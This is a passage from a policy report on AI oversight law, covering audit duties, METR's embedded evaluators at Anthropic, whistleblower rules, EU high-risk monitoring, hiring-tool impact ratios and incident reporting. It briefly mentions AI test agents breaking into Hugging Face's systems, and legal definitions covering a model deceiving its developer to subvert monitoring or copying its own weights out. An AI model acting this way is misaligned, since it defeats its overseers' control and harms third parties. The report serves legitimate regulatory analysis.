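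METR has had to correct the impression that it audits companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The confusion is understandable, because a developer's announcement that outsiders "evaluated" a model can sound like assurance about the whole company.

### The audit duty in law

Some state bills have required developers to retain an outside evaluator, but legislators have found this requirement hard to keep. According to CSIS, California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act had one from the start but lost it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its version. A Michigan bill also contains one, but the bill is far from final approval, and CSIS thinks the requirement could be removed, as California's was.

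The EU AI Act does not require outside evaluation, but the Code of Practice does, unless a signatory's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the signatory can't find suitable experts. AI companies complained that even this requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

These provisions call for different work, although CSIS treats them all as one issue. The Code requires outsiders to evaluate the model, while Illinois requires them to examine the company's compliance. A developer whose framework promises no outside tests could therefore pass the Illinois audit without any outsider running its models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois duty to audits under laws on online content, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. In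 Cooley's view, regulators are moving from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended.

### What Illinois requires

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The company chooses the auditor, and the state does not license or approve the auditor. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

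The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention staff interviews or access to models. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes a model, but a company could dispute that.

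The audit report must contain:

- a finding on whether the company has substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information that the auditor reviewed;
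- the names of the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

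Officials who request the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so the legislators apparently expected the state to have some, but they did not explain how it would get them. This is a serious flaw, because only the attorney general can enforce the act and may need the details that the company considers secret.

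The audit also covers less than summaries of the law suggest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the statute limits the audit to one section. That section deals with safety frameworks, model reports, misleading statements, summaries of risks from internal use, and the audit itself. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would check how a company handles incidents only against the promises in its framework.

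A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but it could still lead to one, because it might provide evidence that the company broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, so they can fix problems before anyone has to publish them.

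### Licensed verifiers

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would create a stricter system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion on 4 June 2026. Under the bill, CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", and every large developer would have to retain one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act |
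|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance, internal controls, and whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough |
| How often | Every year | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by CAISI |
| Who receives the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |

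CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A verifier might have to file a supplementary report if new evidence cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence for a material failure of independence or for obsolete methods.

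The sponsors prefer private verifiers to a federal inspectorate because they expect them to be more agile. They argue in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* that private organisations can use the same technologies as the developers. CAISI would receive $100 million a year to run the system and its other programmes. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, considers the proposed audit more onerous than the EU's rules for AI products, which allow a manufacturer to declare that its own product conforms.

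The draft's main advantage over Illinois's law is that a verifier could fault a company for a weak framework, even if the company followed it perfectly. But verifiers would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was acceptably low, and nobody can yet measure that risk with confidence. The draft would also make verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But full immunity goes too far, because it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless audit.

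California has begun to organise a similar profession. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them, the laws regulate the people who do the checking but don't require developers to hire them. The state's November proposals would add that requirement. Virginia's legislature considered licensing verifiers in 2026 but settled for a study, the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

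### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave outsiders access before any law required it. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. In September, Anthropic had defined their role as verifying that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

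According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. But the company may redact non-public information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and share their conclusions with the public.

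METR's first reports under this arrangement, published on 5 November, show how much depends on redaction. One covered AI research and development, where a model that greatly speeds up the work could help produce more dangerous successors faster than anyone can make them safe. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside check should reveal this sort of disagreement, and Anthropic could not suppress it.

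According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR said was open to several plausible interpretations.

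Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and competitors can learn from each other's safety work. Publication also lets people evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, more because of the terms of access than because of METR.

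Anthropic has other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, which makes Accenture a questionable fit. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better and says it is paying because neither exists yet.

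In September, a month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants are stricter and would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

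METR's public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that friendships have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors represent an agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR can only publish its findings, with the redactions Anthropic requires.

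### Employees as a check

Employees may notice a problem long before any outsider does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Illinois adopted much the same rules and requires the company to update the employee every month on its investigation.

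Both laws cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across falsified test results while working on an unrelated product would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor, though SB 1047 had covered contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

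General whistleblower laws still apply, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The Illinois act states that other employees keep their existing rights to report violations of it. But they lack the special protection for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law. Because the rules are so new and the frameworks so vague, many of the most important warnings could be about dangers of this kind.

New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The draft federal act would cover independent contractors and entitle people who suffer retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. But it protects only reports that a company has violated federal AI law, and unlike the laws in California and Illinois, it doesn't require an anonymous internal channel.

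In Europe, the Code of Practice mentions whistleblower measures only as examples of a healthy attitude to risk. The EU's general whistleblower directive provides the actual protection. It applies to breaches of the AI Act, and CSIS describes it as already quite strict. It also covers contractors and former staff, so it protects more people than the American state laws do.

Retaliation is also hard to judge from outside. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher for sharing confidential information with an embedded evaluator, and the researcher says the real reason was that they had raised safety concerns. Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably control how its staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts, but it may also enforce those rules most strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders could not tell why the researcher was dismissed without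 knowing what the researcher shared and how the company treated similar cases.

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 might not protect such a researcher if the company retaliated. An evaluator such as METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so on a plain reading the act does not cover disclosures to it. This is a problem for the new arrangements, in which embedded evaluators depend on frank conversations with staff. Lawmakers could fix it by adding approved auditors and evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell.

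### Should audits be compulsory?

When audits are voluntary, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to one. A legal duty to be audited covers every large developer and gives auditors a right to records that a company might otherwise withhold. Critics of such a duty question whether anyone can do the audits well.

Few organisations are qualified to audit frontier developers. Accounting firms know how to examine records and internal controls but have little experience with frontier models, while groups such as METR have the opposite strengths. Joint teams could meet the Illinois requirements, since an auditor may contract the technical experts it lacks. But such experts are scarce, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic. The draft federal act would worsen the shortage by requiring each large developer to undergo roughly two audits a year.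 Illinois gave the market 18 months to prepare, which seems reasonable for a first round of audits limited to compliance.

The lack of settled standards is a deeper problem. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these cover how to gather and weigh evidence, not how safe a model should be. Stanciuc notes that there are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and no agreed method can measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. On this view, outsiders should first investigate the risks as scientists would, by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence, rather than only checking the claims companies choose to make.

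This argument is a stronger objection to the federal draft than to Illinois's requirements. The federal draft would have a verifier decide whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low, which takes the science that Cotra says is missing. Illinois asks auditors to establish facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or gave its safety staff the authority it described. Auditors can do that now, and Illinois is right to require it without waiting for the science. If a promise is too vague to check, the auditor can at least say so in the published report, which would put some pressure on the company to make the promise more specific.

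The remaining objection is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois ban on financial interests removes the most blatant conflicts, but the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial relationship like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. The ban also does not address the auditor's hope of being hired again. Illinois already charges large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the act. The state could add the cost of audits to that fee and assign the auditors itself, so that a developer could not replace an auditor for writing a harsh report.

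## How are high-risk systems monitored in use?

Rules on high-risk systems address harms that audits of frontier developers do little about, such as when a much simpler program rejects someone's job application. Much of the evidence of these harms appears only once a system is in use. A hiring tool that works well on the applications its developer tested may work badly on those that one employer receives. Later, the job market may change, the developer may update the software, or recruiters may come to trust the tool's scores too much.

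Legislators divide the work of noticing such problems between the developer and the deployer. The developer understands the software and can compare many customers, but rarely meets the people the software affects. Those people deal with the deployer, which usually can't see how the software works.

### What counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status under the EU AI Act. The first concerns regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, that product law requires an outside body to assess. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. The second route covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts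 and elections. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery out of most of the act. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

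A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that converts CVs into a common format could therefore qualify for the exception, unlike one that scores candidates. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Developers also can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, according to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

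Developers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and legislators kept a shorter form without the summary of the developer's grounds for claiming the exception. Regulators can still request the full reasoning, but a journalist or rejected applicant using the database will have little chance of spotting an unjustified claim.

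Other frameworks cover many of the same decisions but differ in how much influence the AI must have.

| Framework | What it covers | How much the AI must matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses in eight areas, and safety-related AI in regulated products | The developer intends the system for a listed use, beyond minor tasks |
| Korea's AI Basic Act ("high-impact") | Energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear plants, transport, hiring, lending, public services, school assessment and some others | The system could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights |
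| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare, essential government services | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| US federal agencies ("high-impact") | Decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety | The output is a principal basis for the decision |

The federal category comes from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It applies to federal agencies but not to private companies. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and give people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

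The tests can give different results when a person makes the final decision. Suppose an official reads every application but starts with those that the software ranks highest. The EU would treat the software as high-risk, and Colorado's law would probably cover it too, since the ranking affects who gets attention. A federal agency could argue that the official's own reading was the principal basis for each decision. The federal test is therefore the easiest to avoid, even though people tend to defer to a ranking when they believe they are judging independently.

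Colorado's original AI Act was the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

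### From design to daily use

The EU requires developers of high-risk systems to start managing risks during design. They must identify the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the result. They must repeat this process throughout the system's life, using what they learn after release.

The developer must also build the system so that it records events automatically. The logs must help people trace risks and monitor how the system works, but for most systems the act does not list which events to record. Whoever controls the logs, whether developer or deployer, must keep them for at least six months.

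The developer and the deployer share responsibility for human oversight. The developer provides the means for a person to interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. The deployer appoints people with the training and authority to do so. These people must watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A recruiter does not provide real oversight if they have ten seconds per applicant and need a manager's permission to disagree with the software.

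Before selling the system, the developer checks that it meets the requirements and registers it in the EU database. For most of the listed uses, this check involves no outside body. Public authorities must also register their own use of high-risk systems.

After release, the developer must follow a written plan for post-market monitoring, actively collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs, including data from deployers. The original act required the Commission to set a mandatory template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties begin. The European Union presents this as flexibility for developers, but regulators will find plans in different formats harder to compare.

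Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must tell people when they use a listed system to make or assist decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

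Colorado requires less monitoring but requires records to be kept longer. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring and tell them about important updates. Deployers must keep records for at least three years after a decision. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain the software's role in plain language to the person affected, who can then ask for human review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. Deployers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer could meet all these duties without comparing the results for men and women.

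### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most duties of their developers and deployers. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus does not expressly delay the articles on registration and post-market monitoring, which are in other parts of the act. In practice they are delayed too, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

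The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards translate broad legal requirements into procedures that a company can follow, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Many member states had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The European Union concluded that keeping the original dates would raise costs too much. That is a fair argument, since without standards a small developer would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

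Applicants, borrowers and others must wait another 16 months for protection from the listed uses. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they do not require a developer to keep logs or monitor its product. The delay also rewards governments for missing their own deadlines. But the new dates will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another extension.

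A more lasting problem is the exemption for systems already on the market. If a developer sells the first unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without complying. Legislators also moved this cutoff when they postponed the rules. A developer that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell it to private employers in 2031 without the logs the rules require. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

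The exemption ends when the developer significantly changes the design. Most software changes often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly. But the rule gives developers a reason to leave a poor design alone, since a major improvement would make every duty apply at once.

### A system that screens job applicants

The EU's list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Suppose a retailer buys a screening system after the rules take effect. A sound arrangement would work as follows:

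1. The developer designs the log to record the time of each application, the software version, the score, and whether the recruiter followed the recommendation.
2. The retailer tells applicants about the system and appoints a trained recruiter who can overrule it.
3. Every month, a manager who does not make the hiring decisions compares the results for different groups and reads a sample of rejected applications.
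4. If the manager has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the retailer stops using it and informs the developer and the authorities.
5. The developer checks whether other customers have the same problem. If the software is at fault, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

Some failures also trigger a separate duty to report a serious incident by a deadline.

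The monthly comparison is the weakest part, because the act does not explicitly require it. A deployer must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, but the act sets no interval, no measure of fairness and no threshold at which the retailer must act. How well the retailer monitors the system therefore depends heavily on what the developer writes in the manual, and a developer may not want to help customers find faults in its product.

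The retailer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The Omnibus now allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, if they strictly need it and no other data would do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The retailer could calculate selection rates by ethnicity and send the developer those rates but not the applicants' records, which makes it harder for the developer to find the cause of any bias. The Omnibus permits this use of the data but doesn't require it, so a retailer can avoid finding out whether its system is biased.

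### What a ratio of 0.70 means

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and the software selects 150 from the first group and 105 from the second. The selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent. Their ratio, often called the impact ratio, is:

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

Applicants in the second group passed the screen 70 percent as often as those in the first. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio does not show what caused the difference. The software might penalise employment gaps that are irrelevant to the job, or more people in one group might lack a licence that the job requires.

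The ratio also does not account for the number of applicants. If the two groups' true pass rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times with 500 applicants in each group, but about once in seven with 100. A small employer could therefore see a ratio of 0.70 one month and a normal figure the next without changing anything.

A ratio above 0.8 does not prove fairness either. With 5,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30 percent and 25.5 percent give a ratio of 0.85, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. The ratio also depends on how high the selection rates are. A nine-percentage-point gap gives a ratio of 0.70 when the rates are 30 and 21 percent, but 0.90 when they are 90 and 81 percent.

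The retailer should treat the ratio of 0.70 as a reason to investigate. It should find out which criteria lower the second group's scores, whether those criteria predict good work, and whether another method would select equally capable people with a smaller gap. It should also check the earlier stages of recruitment, because the ratio leaves out people who never saw the advertisement.

### Do employers comply?

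Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

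For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool. Employers also had wide discretion over whether the law covered their tools. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, and an employer can say that its recruiters give more weight to their own judgement. When an employer posted no report or notice, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

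Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It found one case of non-compliance at the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Few people complain about software they don't know an employer has used, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

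This history shows the risk of self-classification. The EU's rules reduce that risk by requiring developers that claim the exception for minor tasks to register anyway, so regulators at least know which claims to check. Colorado has no such register, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The required notices should still help, because a rejected applicant will learn that software played a part and can tell the attorney general if something seems wrong.

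### Why monitoring is difficult

Even a willing employer may struggle. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from CAISI, collected the difficulties that practitioners face. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, according to whether it checks that a system:

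- still performs its function;
- runs reliably on its infrastructure;
- works well for the people who use it;
- resists attack and misuse;
- complies with the law;
- has good or bad effects on society at large.

An employer could do well on several of these and still discriminate. For example, its screening system may run without interruption, resist hackers and satisfy recruiters while rejecting qualified people.

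Practitioners told the researchers that they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Some did not know how to respond when they found an anomaly. Logs were another problem because a modern system may run across several companies' servers, each with its own records. In the retailer's case, the developer might have records of the scores, a cloud company of the technical errors and the retailer of the final decisions, so tracing a rejected application would require combining all three.

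Drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's performance, is also hard to detect. The usual method is to compare outputs with correct answers, but Rao and colleagues found that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Hiring is an extreme case because the retailer eventually learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well those it rejected would have done. If the software wrongly rejects good candidates, the retailer may never find out from its performance data.

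Incentives make these problems worse. Monitoring costs money, and a company that looks for faults may find some it would rather not disclose. Workshop participants also warned about the "streetlight effect", the habit of measuring what is easy to measure. A manager may report the software's uptime every week because the figure is easy to get, but never check whether its scores are valid.

The CAISI report collects expert opinions and earlier research, so it cannot show how common each problem is. It also concentrates on generative AI, whose varied outputs are harder to check than a simple score. Its findings support the EU's decision to wait for standards, but also suggest that standards alone will not be enough. Regulators will need to inspect logs and results themselves, because a company with an excellent monitoring plan may have no staff with time to carry it out.

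### General-purpose agents

Rules based on how a product is used work best when its developer knows what it is for. A general-purpose agent can both book travel and rank job applicants. Its developer cannot list every task in advance, and tests before release cannot cover them all.

The European Commission proposes to classify general-purpose systems by how their developers present them. If a developer markets an agent for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent choosing between candidates. Colorado's law is more lenient towards developers. It generally excludes a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided that a usage policy forbids using it for them.

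The Commission's approach prevents developers from profiting from a use that they officially forbid, but it leaves them with two unattractive choices. A developer that allows every use would have to manage the risks of policing, lending, education and much else. One that firmly excludes all high-risk uses can shift the burden to its customers, because a business that changes an agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes its provider. A small shop that tells an agent to rank job applicants could take on a software developer's duties, perhaps without realising it.

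The Omnibus gives such businesses some help by requiring the original developer to provide documentation, describe known failures and grant technical access for testing. However, the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop would then have the most duties despite knowing the least about the system. Schwab and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the places they studied, where companies that build general-purpose models have few binding duties.

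Supervision is also divided. When a company builds an agent on its own model, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that company as the developer, except in areas such as border control and the courts. National authorities supervise the other businesses that deploy the agent. If the agent treats applicants unfairly, one authority may have the technical evidence while another has the complaints.

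AI is sometimes used for a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to use it that way. A manager might ask an agent to "deal with the inbox", and the agent might sort the job applications it finds there and leave the weakest unanswered. An employee might also paste CVs into a chatbot through a personal account. Participants in the CAISI workshops described such unofficial use as an obstacle, because a company cannot monitor a system it does not know its staff are using.

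Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring every general-purpose agent sold to businesses to include logs, an off switch and a way for staff to review its actions, whatever its stated purpose. The full high-risk duties would still apply only to listed uses. The added cost should be modest because developers already record much of what their agents do. A business that discovered an unplanned use could then check the records to find out who had been affected.

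## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

Logs can help a business trace its own failure, while incident reporting is meant to warn others. Tests before release miss some failures, and a weakness in one company's model or test environment may exist at its competitors too. Companies have little reason to volunteer such news. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a legal duty to report narrows the gap between what developers and governments know. They think this matters most while experts still disagree about the risks, because real incidents can resolve disagreements that theory cannot.

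How much a government learns depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the event.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It is any of the following:

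- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

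The first three definitions require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. By then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the stolen copy. Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed, and then only if the developer finds that several disputed conditions are all met.

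The EU AI Act covers much smaller harms. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers a single death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could therefore qualify even if it injured no one.

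The law firm Freshfields points out that this guidance covers only high-risk systems. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice supplies the details. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of model weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. A developer that has signed the Code must report such a breach even if nobody is hurt. This is a clear improvement on the American definition, because a report of stolen weights is most useful before the thief has used them.

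### When the clock starts

| Framework | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | A finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
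| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident | National authorities |

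When the reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. New York and Illinois make this delay harder because their 72-hour deadlines start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

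California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a starting date of 1 January 2028 for Illinois. However, the text from the Illinois General Assembly applies that date to the safety framework and the audit, and gives no date in the section on incidents. On a plain reading, developers there must report incidents from 2027, when the act takes effect. In the EU, the reporting duties for high-risk systems will not apply until the rules that classify those systems do.

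A report to an American state can be very short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file a report. Developers may amend a report later but do not have to.

The European report is closer to an investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories of the Code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. They must update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final version within 60 days. MLex (2025) reported that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. A developer can meet the short first deadline by reporting what it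 knows and add the explanation later, so engineers don't have to write a full account while they are still trying to stop the damage.

### Who learns from the reports

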